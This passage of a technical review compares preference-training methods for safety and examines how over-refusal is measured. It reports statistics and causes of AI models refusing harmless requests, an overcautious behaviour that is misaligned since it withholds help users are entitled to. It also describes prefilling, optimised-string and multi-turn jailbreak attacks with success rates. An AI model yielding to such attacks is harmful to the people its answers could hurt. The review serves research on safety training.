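S is the probability that people judge the answer safe, S̄ is the average of S over the model's answers to the prompt, and H is how often people find the answer more helpful than the model's others. The score is a product, like OpenAI's reward for safe-completions, with constants added so that a zero on one quality doesn't cancel the other. But the constants can let an unsafe answer outscore a safe one, which contradicts the ranking. If S̄ is 0.9, the most helpful unsafe answer scores 1.35 and the least helpful safe one 0.95. Setting α to 0.5 makes the safe answer score higher. The proof assumes that the pairs come from the model in training, but the experiments mostly used public datasets.

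The researchers trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. They measured helpfulness by the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of ordinary instructions, and safety by using a classifier to judge its answers to harmful prompts.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness pairs only | 11.0 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety pairs only | 4.3 | 96.9% |
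| DPO, both | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| IPO, both | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| BFPO, both | 13.3 | 95.2% |

Surprisingly, DPO on the mixture was less safe than DPO with no safety pairs, which the paper attributes to the model learning more from the helpfulness data. IPO, an older method, like BFPO, uses a squared loss, but it gives every pair the same target. It recovered most of the lost safety, so the form of the loss seems to matter more than the combined ranking. BFPO also drew equal numbers of safety and helpfulness pairs for each batch. Without that balancing and with α at zero, it produced 88.8% harmless answers, slightly below IPO, though its helpfulness rose to 15.6.

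The ranking looks more useful in a second experiment, which started from Zephyr, a chat model already trained with DPO for helpfulness. Zephyr answered 9,000 harmful prompts twice each, and a classifier picked out about 1,500 that had drawn harmful answers. A second model ranked the answers by helpfulness, so the process needed no human labels. Training on these pairs with BFPO raised the share of harmless answers from 62.9% to 88.8%, compared with 74.4% for DPO and 72.8% for IPO. Helpfulness rose from 11.0 to 14.4. The paper's headline safety score rose less, from 61.0 to 73.9, because it averages the share of harmless answers with scores on multiple-choice tests of bias and ethics, which barely moved. BFPO may have done better here because it has a rule for pairs in which both answers are harmful, and some prompts had drawn such pairs. None of these scores measures over-refusal.

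### SafeDPO swaps and discards pairs

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the DPO loss and edits the data. It starts with pairs labelled for helpfulness, in which each answer is also labelled safe or unsafe.

1. If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
2. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
3. If both are unsafe, the program discards the pair.

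The third rule can be expensive, as it would have removed about a third of Meta's safety pairs for Llama 2.

The rules follow from a stricter aim than Safe RLHF's limit on average harm, because SafeDPO's objective forbids every unsafe answer. Kim and colleagues express this by giving unsafe answers a reward of minus infinity. The best model then gives them zero probability and divides the rest among the safe answers:

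$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\quad\text{for safe } y$$

Under that reward, a safe answer always beats an unsafe one, which justifies the swap. Pairs of unsafe answers can be discarded because they never need comparing. The paper proves that DPO on the edited pairs has the same loss as DPO on labels generated by this reward.

The proof assumes that the starting model gives safe answers at least some minimum probability on every prompt, that helpfulness scores are bounded, and that the safety labels are correct. It describes the best possible model, which a real training run doesn't reach. A language model gives every answer some probability above zero, so training can make unsafe answers less likely but can't rule them out.

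To go further in that direction, SafeDPO adds a margin Δ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_{\text{safe}}-\hat r_{\text{unsafe}}-\Delta\big)$$

The experiments mostly used a Δ of 10. At the start of training, this nearly doubles such a pair's weight in the gradient, from 0.5 to almost 1. Once the gap in implicit reward reaches 2, the weight falls to 0.12 for an ordinary pair but stays close to 1 for a pair with the margin. The margin therefore gives safety more weight. Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the best model unchanged, but it changes where a finite run ends up, and at a Δ of 50 helpfulness suffered. *BSO* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that the margin is a heuristic not derived from the objective.

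The next table compares ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same pairs. A cost model measured safety, and the helpfulness scale runs from 0 for the starting model to 10 for the model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 38.6% | 10.0 |
| Same, without pairs whose winner is unsafe | 50.5% | 9.0 |
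| DPO, harmlessness labels | 76.8% | 1.0 |
| Same, with a margin of 10 | 93.9% | 3.4 |
| SafeDPO, with a margin of 10 | 97.2% | 4.9 |

Deleting the pairs that reward unsafe answers helps only a little. Training on harmlessness labels works better, but it still rewards the less harmful of two unsafe answers, which SafeDPO avoids. According to the paper, adding the margin can't make other versions of DPO as safe as SafeDPO, yet the result in the fourth row is within about three points of SafeDPO's.

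### SafeDPO against Safe RLHF

Five people rated answers to 100 prompts. They judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. With so few prompts, these differences are too small to favor either method. The stronger argument for SafeDPO is that its training is much simpler.

On XSTest, SafeDPO answered all 200 harmful prompts safely, while Safe RLHF answered 84.5% of them safely. But SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the 250 borderline prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher refusal rate to the hard constraint, since training a model never to give unsafe answers can also lead it to avoid answers that resemble them.

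The ranking also depends on which model scores the answers. With scoring models very similar to the ones Safe RLHF had trained against, Safe RLHF got 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO got 1.3. Safe RLHF did not keep that lead with a different pair of scoring models or with GPT-4, so it had probably overfit to its own reward model.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, tested SafeDPO independently on three models. It beat plain DPO by about two points on direct harmful requests. Against prompts ending in an optimised string of characters, it did worse than plain DPO on all three models, and on Mistral the share of safe answers fell from 65% to 47%. The researchers had already given every harmful prompt a safe winner and an unsafe loser, so SafeDPO had no pairs to swap or discard, and the results test only its margin.

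### Suppressing harm without learning to refuse

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. The gap of 2 in the wifi example could also have come from lowering the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected one's by 25. The loss would be the same, but the chosen answer would have become about 150 times less likely. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, and the loss does not ensure that those answers are safe.

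Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that this makes DPO a poor way to teach refusal. Once a gap opens between the two answers, training pushes less on both, even if the model has mostly learned what to avoid. As they predicted, DPO had made the words of a refusal less likely than before training in a model that had already begun a harmful answer.

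*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports a worse case, in which DPO moved probability from refusals to answers with the opposite meaning. This happened when the two answers in a pair were too similar, and filtering out such pairs prevented this shift.

The remedy that Zhao, Cai and colleagues propose, called DOOR, separates the two jobs:

$$-\log\pi(\text{refusal}\mid\text{prompt}+\text{start of harmful answer})\;-\;\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{harmful})}{\pi_0(\text{harmful})}\right)$$

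The first term trains the model to refuse even after a few words of a harmful answer, and its effect doesn't fade when the harmful answer becomes unlikely. The second term separately lowers the probability of the harmful answer. A variant, W-DOOR, puts more weight on words such as "cannot" that turn an answer into a refusal. It identifies them as words that a DPO-trained model makes much more likely than the starting model does. The team also mixed in ordinary examples, with a weight of 0.2 on the safety loss and 0.8 on the rest, so the method again uses an explicit weight for safety.

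The table gives results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. "Imitation" means ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. The training data for every trained model included the same examples of interrupted harmful answers.

| Training | Prefilling attack succeeds | Optimised-string attack succeeds | Multi-turn attack succeeds | Refusals on XSTest |
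|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Imitation | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Imitation alone removes most of DPO's disadvantage on prefilling attacks, which supports the view that DPO teaches refusal weakly. But DPO did as well as imitation against optimised strings, and no method helped much against attacks over several turns. W-DOOR refused more than DOOR on XSTest.

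The method of Zhao, Wang and colleagues weights the upward and downward pushes separately and reduces the weight on whichever answer the model already handles more easily. For harmful prompts, that was more often the safe answer, so the method often pushes harder against harm and less hard towards refusal, the opposite of what DOOR's argument recommends. It still raised the share of safe answers to direct harmful requests from 84% to 92% on one model, and by three to seven percentage points on two others. Neither team tested the other's method on its own data, so it is unclear which push DPO should strengthen.

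### When the author of an answer gives away the label

Developers can get the safe answers for the chosen side of each pair from people, from a stronger model or from the model in training. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these sources on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the same 10,000 prompts each time. The figures are the share of 100 harmful requests to which the models gave a fully harmful answer after DPO, as judged by GPT-4o.

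| Chosen and rejected answers | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| Best over worst from 11 models | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Best over worst of the model's own | 16% | 3% | 29% |

A reward model picked the best and worst answers in the last two rows. The sources made almost no difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

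When GPT-4o's answers were the winners, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell winners from losers almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of what makes an answer safe. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that DPO allows this because relying on any feature that predicts the winner lowers the loss, whether or not that feature is the reason for the preference. But Wang and colleagues could not identify the cue. Equalising length, cleaning up formatting and matching relevance in pairs that ranked human-chosen answers above the model's own left the attack rate between 49% and 60%, compared with 51% before.

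A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that nobody checked whether GPT-4o's answer was safer than the rejected answer it was paired with. The models had already had some safety training, so some of the rejected answers may have been good refusals. The last two rows give a fairer comparison, because a reward model chose both answers in each. Between those rows, using only the model's own answers lowered the attack rate on all six models, by 2 to 15 points. With 100 test prompts, the smaller differences could be chance, and a second measure, which searches for stock refusal phrases, often gave different results from GPT-4o.

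Using several models may be a problem only when knowing which model wrote a response helps predict whether it wins. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), which studies general training data, found more signs of such shortcuts when one fixed model wrote every winner and another wrote every loser than when a varied pool supplied both. This explanation would reconcile the two findings, since a mixed pool weakens the link between authorship and label, and using one model for both sides removes it.

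Style can still mislead within a single source. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) names trigger words and formatting as two common shortcuts in the safety training of reasoning models. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) warns that ordinary safety pairs reinforce refusals the model would rarely write by itself. Its method instead selects pairs by a combined safety and helpfulness score, favouring answers close to the model's natural output. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals the model produced under instruction.

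### Changing the balance later

A developer who trains with separate helpfulness and safety scores can change the weight between them and run reinforcement learning again on the same reward models. With DPO, the developer has to change the pairs, their proportions or the margin, and then retrain. If the labellers rated helpfulness and safety separately, a program can reorder the pairs in minutes, as SafeDPO does, but people have to read the answers again if the labellers only marked which one was better, because the data doesn't show why.

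Even with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, a developer has limited control over how to weigh the two. SafeDPO's swap applies to any unsafe answer, no matter how slight the harm or how useful the answer, and raising Δ can only strengthen the preference for safety. A developer who wanted to tolerate minor violations for a large gain in helpfulness would need labels for the severity of harm.

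Some methods keep an adjustable weight λ by reintroducing extra models to score the answers. Kim and colleagues tested one such method, PeCAN, at several values of λ. Lowering λ from 3.2 to 0.15 cut safe answers from 91% to 48% and raised helpfulness from 0.6 to 5.4 on the scale used for SafeDPO. Each value still required a new training run.

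## How the trained models behave: refusals, unsafe answers and lost capability

With any training method, developers have to check how often the finished model gives unsafe answers to harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how well it still does on ordinary tests. Published results vary widely, partly because the models and tests differ.

### What the refusal tests contain

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and 200 harmful prompts with similar wording. OR-Bench has about 80,000 borderline prompts written by a language model, plus several hundred harmful ones. Researchers often use only its hard subset. FalseReject, from 2025, sorts borderline prompts into 44 categories of risk and supplies answers that developers can train on.

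A developer needs results for both harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose model A answers 1% of harmful requests unsafely and refuses 30% of borderline ones, while model B answers 4% of harmful requests unsafely and refuses 3% of borderline ones. A developer who measured only unsafe answers would choose A, and one who measured only refusals would choose B.

The choice between A and B depends on what users ask as well as on both rates. If 100,000 requests include 100 harmful and 900 borderline ones, A gives one unsafe answer and 270 needless refusals, while B gives four and 27. Choosing A therefore prevents three unsafe answers but adds 243 needless refusals, or 81 for each unsafe answer prevented. With only 100 borderline requests, it would add nine for each. Either number might be justified if the unsafe answer would help someone make a weapon, but not if it would be a mild insult.

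### How the counts go wrong

The simplest way to count refusals is to search answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot". This misses answers that avoid the question without using those phrases, and it wrongly counts answers that apologize and then help. Most recent studies use a language model to judge the answers instead.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested how much the choice of judge matters by having a Llama model and a Qwen model sort the same answers into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. The judges' over-refusal rates for the tested models had a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation for unsafe answers was only 0.36. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, answered 0.11% of harmful prompts unsafely based on the Llama judge's labels and 1.12% based on the Qwen judge's.

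The judges mostly disagreed about answers that gave partial or indirect help, or that opened with a warning and then complied. Whether such an answer is unsafe depends on the content policy, and the judges' instructions mentioned only "toxic, harmful, or discriminatory content". Violation rates from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare, even when the prompts are the same.

One of the researchers also read 50 XSTest answers on which the judges had disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. If the judges had given opposing verdicts on every answer, these figures could add up to at most 50, not 88. The researcher may have counted a refusal and a safe answer as the same verdict. The check is therefore weak evidence that the Llama judge, which supplied the main results, is better.

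### What the 2026 audit found

Al Hasan and Biswas gathered more than 7 million answers by testing 21 openly available models on OR-Bench, XSTest and two collections of text about demographic groups (ToxiGen and BOLD). The table shows some of these models' results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
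| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon 3, 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata, 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The Qwen 2.5 models had low rates of both over-refusal and violations, while Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both. Across all the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, which Al Hasan and Biswas take to mean that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about how it handles harmful requests.

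That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata, whose over-refusal rate is more than three times the next highest. Without it, the correlation in the paper's OR-Bench results is about −0.38, so the models that refused more harmless prompts tended to answer fewer harmful ones unsafely. With so few models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. A comparison between models also can't show what would happen if a developer made one model more cautious. Better-trained models may do well on both measures, which would hide a trade-off that each developer faces.

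The audit gives stronger evidence that late training matters more than the underlying model. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 model and Qwen 2.5 share the same pretrained Qwen model. Both rarely refused harmless prompts, but R1 gave unsafe answers to 15.7% of harmful prompts, while Qwen 2.5 gave none.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that refusal behavior is stable within a model family, but their Llama figures fit this poorly. Over-refusal on OR-Bench was 10.4% for the small Llama 2 model, 3.7% for Llama 3.1 at about the same size, and 0.3% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

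The audit's XSTest rates seem to be wrong. Each one matches a whole number of prompts out of 450, the combined total of harmless and harmful prompts, but the paper defines over-refusal as a share of the harmless prompts only. If the researchers divided by the wrong total, Llama 3's over-refusal rate should be 7.6% instead of 4.2%, and the smaller DeepSeek model's rate of unsafe answers should be 28% instead of 12.4%. The ranking of the models would stay the same.

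Even after that correction, a model's refusal rate can differ widely between two tests. Airavata refused 41% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but about 3% of XSTest's. Teuken, a European model, refused 5% on OR-Bench and about 20% on XSTest. A developer who tested only one kind of borderline prompt could miss most of a model's over-refusal.

Refusal rates also vary by subject, which an average doesn't show. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, the earlier Llama 3 model declined to give a response that might seem discriminatory. These mentions of a group resemble the refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues found in harmless parts of harmful prompts.

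Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any model and group. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models generally protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups. However, DeepSeek's smaller model did worst on prompts about Jewish people and Llama 3.1 did worst on prompts about women, with both rates below 1%.

### Developers' own figures

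The audit covers only models with public weights. For most of the leading commercial models, the main source is the system card, a report that the developer publishes with each release.

In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported harmless answers to 98.76% of requests that broke its policy, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4, so the share of unsafe answers fell by more than half. Over-refusal was 0.08%, compared with 0.05% for Opus 4, but the margins of error were larger than the difference.

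These rates can't be compared with Llama 3's 11% on OR-Bench because Anthropic uses its own prompts. They are also too close to the best possible scores to distinguish models well. By February 2026, Anthropic had added harder, experimental tests of both harmful and harmless requests to its card for Claude Opus 4.6.

The company's later cards report mixed results. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and still gave harmless answers to most single harmful requests. In longer conversations, its answers were sometimes more detailed than Anthropic wanted. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that on cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A model can therefore improve on general tests and still trade helpfulness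 for safety in a particular field.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, with safer handling of harmful requests and more help with legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that the new model refuses fewer harmless requests. It also reports fewer excessive or judgmental caveats, which a count of refusals would not include.

OpenAI built its main safety tests around conversations in which its existing models had not yet responded ideally. This keeps the tests difficult, but it can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a random tenth of prompts. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would score zero and the second about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its tests of resistance to attack, where older models score lower because the prompts were designed to defeat them.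 The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would be fairer if the failures came mostly from models older than both, and they may have, because OpenAI introduced this kind of test before Astra. The company also warns against comparing scores across system cards, since its policies, graders and prompts change.

A user may see a different refusal rate from the one in a system card. OpenAI runs the tests in its system cards without the safeguards that surround the released model, such as classifiers that block some answers. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where standing instructions tell the model how to behave, than through the API without those instructions. OpenAI has also trained Astra so that it can be more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

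### Why correct labels can still teach over-refusal

Badly labelled data explains some over-refusal, as in OpenAI's early experiment where refusals won too many comparisons. But a model can learn to over-refuse even when its data pairs every harmful prompt with a refusal and every harmless prompt with a helpful answer. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause inside the model and in how training changes it.

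They first examined the model's representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a prompt. When they plotted these for the small Llama 2 chat model, harmful and borderline prompts formed separate groups at layer 13 of 32, then overlapped more in deeper layers. The model seems to detect the difference and then use it less. But a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in a representation, so the overlap doesn't prove the difference disappeared.

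The researchers then compared gradients. A training example's gradient gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise the example's loss fastest, and how steeply the loss would rise. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so harmful examples produce similar gradients, and their effects add up. Helpful answers to borderline prompts have little in common, so their gradients point in many directions and reinforce each other less.

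Take a borderline prompt for which the data contains a correct, helpful answer. Let g_help be the gradient for that answer, g_ref the gradient for a refusal of the same prompt, and g_harm the average gradient of the harmful examples. A small training step of size η on the harmful examples changes the log-odds of refusing the borderline prompt, relative to giving the helpful answer, by about

$$\eta\,(g_{\text{ref}}-g_{\text{help}})\cdot g_{\text{harm}}$$

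The step raises the log-probability of the refusal by η g_ref · g_harm and that of the helpful answer by η g_help · g_harm. The formula is the first increase minus the second. Chen and colleagues found that g_harm was more similar to g_ref than to g_help. Training on harmful prompts therefore makes the model more likely to refuse borderline ones, even though no example trains it to do so. If each step raised the log-odds of refusal by 0.02, fifty steps would multiply the odds by about 2.7, unless training on the borderline examples offset the increase.

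The GOAL method finds the ten main directions of the harmful gradients and removes them from the gradients of the borderline examples. It also adds a loss that pushes the representations of harmful and borderline prompts apart. GOAL leaves the harmful examples' gradients unchanged because the model needs them to learn to refuse, so it stops the borderline examples from adding to the drift in the formula but doesn't remove the drift itself.

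The team trained three existing chat models on 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 borderline examples. The table compares GOAL with ordinary fine-tuning. OKTest is a set of borderline prompts from a source outside the training data.

| Model | Further training | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | OKTest prompts answered | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 7B | None | 62% | 64% | 90% |
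| Gemma, 7B | Ordinary | 58% | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma, 7B | GOAL | 70% | 87% | 97% |
| Llama 2, 7B | None | 26% | 76% | 96% |
| Llama 2, 7B | Ordinary | 66% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama 2, 7B | GOAL | 77% | 97% | 96% |
| Llama 2, 13B | None | 20% | 72% | 96% |
| Llama 2, 13B | Ordinary | 59% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama 2, 13B | GOAL | 73% | 97% | 97% |

On Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, so adding 100 well-labelled borderline examples did more than the new method. Gemma more clearly shows the problem that Chen and colleagues describe. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered fewer of the hard OR-Bench prompts than before, although its training data included prompts from that set with helpful answers. GOAL reversed the loss. All three models are old and fairly small, and the study doesn't show whether gradients behave the same way in current models.

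### What happens to capability

Some researchers call a loss of general ability through safety training a "safety tax". A lower test score can mean that the model refuses some questions or that it answers them worse. For example, if a model gets 80% of a set of chemistry questions right and safety training makes it refuse a tenth of them at random, without affecting its other answers, its score falls to 72%. It would get the same score if it answered everything but made more mistakes. Adding more borderline chemistry prompts to the training data might fix the refusals but probably wouldn't fix the mistakes, so a developer should report how many questions the model refused and how accurate it was on the rest.

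Multiple-choice tests can hide refusals. Many testing programs compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and take the most probable one as its answer, so the model has no chance to refuse.

Chen and colleagues ran four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning changed scores by less than two points in most cases, and some scores rose. With GOAL, the largest drop was 0.7 points. DCR, an older method that adds a training stage to separate harmful from borderline prompts, lowered the larger Llama 2 model's score by between two and five points on each test. Reducing over-refusal can therefore also reduce capability, depending on the method. All these models had already had safety training, so the experiment doesn't measure how that earlier training affected their scores.

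In the experiments described earlier, OpenAI's rule-based rewards barely affected general test scores. Alibaba's researchers found that a large set of safety examples reduced capability, but they avoided the loss by using a smaller, selected mix. Large losses are possible, but they seem to come from particular datasets and methods rather than from safety training itself.

Safeguards can also make a model less useful without changing what it knows. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, but about the same with them, so the safeguards hid the new model's gain. Released models can be limited in the same way. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes safeguards on Fable that block potentially risky exchanges with both legitimate and harmful uses. A security researcher who gets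 no answer from such a model can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

One view is that no training method can remove the conflict between safety and helpfulness, because a model receives a user's text but not the intent behind it. If a locksmith and a burglar send exactly the same question, the model has to treat them alike.

This argument has a precise form. Let b(x) be the share of harmless requests that have the text x, m(x) the share of harmful requests with that text, and a(x) the probability that the model answers it. If the model can only answer or refuse, its over-refusal rate o and violation rate v satisfy

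$$o+v=\sum_x\big[b(x)(1-a(x))+m(x)\,a(x)\big]\;\ge\;\sum_x\min\big(b(x),\,m(x)\big)$$

For each text, the model does best by making whichever error is smaller. The sum on the right measures how much the two groups' requests overlap. If the overlap is 20%, a model that answers 5% of harmful requests must refuse at least 15% of harmless ones. Better training can reduce the sum of these two error rates to the overlap, but no further.

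The limit has two exceptions. A model can give a partial answer that helps the locksmith but is of little use to the burglar, which is the idea behind safe-completions. It can also ask a question, as SAFE-PRO's model does, and the user's reply may distinguish people whose first messages were identical.

The other view is that most over-refusal comes from poor data and poorly designed rewards. Several results support it. Qwen 2.5 had low rates of both errors on OR-Bench, GOAL made Gemma answer more harmless prompts and handle harmful ones more safely, and OpenAI reports improvement on both measures for Astra. These gains would not have been possible if the earlier models had already reached the limit.

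In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) blame data that pairs harmful prompts with refusals and teaches the model little else about safety. They had language models describe an honest, kind and competent character and answer questions from personality and values surveys as that character. They turned the answers into varied scenarios, added a small number of attack prompts with refusals, and fine-tuned models on the result. They report less over-refusal than with standard fine-tuning, more resistance to attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer, and no general loss of ability. This suggests that a model can learn caution from data with few refusals, although the character's kindness and the variety of the scenarios could each explain part of the effect.

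The two views apply to different prompts. A request to kill a Python process is clearly harmless, so a model that refuses it has misread the text, and better training can fix that. XSTest and OR-Bench consist largely of such prompts, and a model could in principle get a perfect score on them without having solved the problem for requests whose wording fits both a harmless and a harmful purpose. Scores on these benchmarks are therefore good evidence that training causes avoidable refusals, but they don't reliably indicate how many refusals would remain after the best possible training.

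### When users explain what they want

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when a user makes a request that looks harmful, then explains its harmless purpose. In one of the 398 requests, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that they are taking a marketing course.

For each request, the researchers made a checklist of facts that would serve the harmless purpose, with 18 items on average. They removed items that could help someone do harm. A language model played the user, following a set sequence of moves such as explaining the purpose, asking again or complaining about the refusal. Another model checked how many items the answers covered, and a third rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5.

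The next table gives results for five of the 14 models. The first four columns of figures show the share of the checklist that the model covered. The last two show how often an answer scored 4 or more for harmfulness, in the first reply and at any point in a conversation with clarification.

| Model | First answer | Purpose stated at once | Conversation with clarification | Conversation without it | Harmful first answer | Harmful answer after clarification |
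|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 29% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 63% | 65% | 43% | 4% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 25% | 53% | 15% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 52% | 57% | 31% | 18% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 71% | 75% | 50% | 9% | 65% |

Averaged over all 14 models, the first answer covered 24% of the checklist when the user didn't state a purpose and 53% when the first message stated it. This is the best evidence here that hiding the user's intent causes models to leave out useful information they could have provided.

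Thirteen of the models covered more of the checklist over a clarified conversation than in one answer to a fully explained request. Zheng and colleagues infer that building up context over a conversation works better than stating the purpose at once. But the extra answers in a conversation could explain the whole difference. A conversation contained about four answers on average, and the researchers counted an item if any answer covered it. Extra turns without clarification also raised coverage, by about 11 points on average, more than the 7-point lead of clarified conversations over single answers.

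The rise in harmful answers has the same complication, because the researchers took the worst answer in each conversation. If Qwen3-Next had a 9.4% chance of giving a harmful answer on each of four independent turns, 33% of conversations would contain at least one. The actual figure was 65%, so clarification probably made this model less careful. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rise was only about four points. Conversations that began with a flat refusal reached about the same harmfulness as the others, so a model's initial caution was a poor predictor of how a conversation would end.

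What users said after a refusal made a large difference to the answers. Explaining the purpose without repeating the request raised coverage to 16 points above the model's average and increased the harmfulness score by 0.32. Repeating the request with the purpose included raised coverage by a similar amount but increased harmfulness by 0.84. When users challenged the refusal or reworded the request without explaining why they wanted the information, coverage fell to 7 points below average and the answers became no safer.

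Someone with bad intentions could give the same explanation as the marketing student, and if the words were the same, a model would have no basis for treating the two differently. The benchmark includes only users with harmless purposes, so it doesn't measure how often such a lie would work. Still, the checklists leave out information that could enable harm, so a model could cover every item without giving a harmful answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the fewest conversations with a harmful answer after clarification, and it covered half of the checklist.
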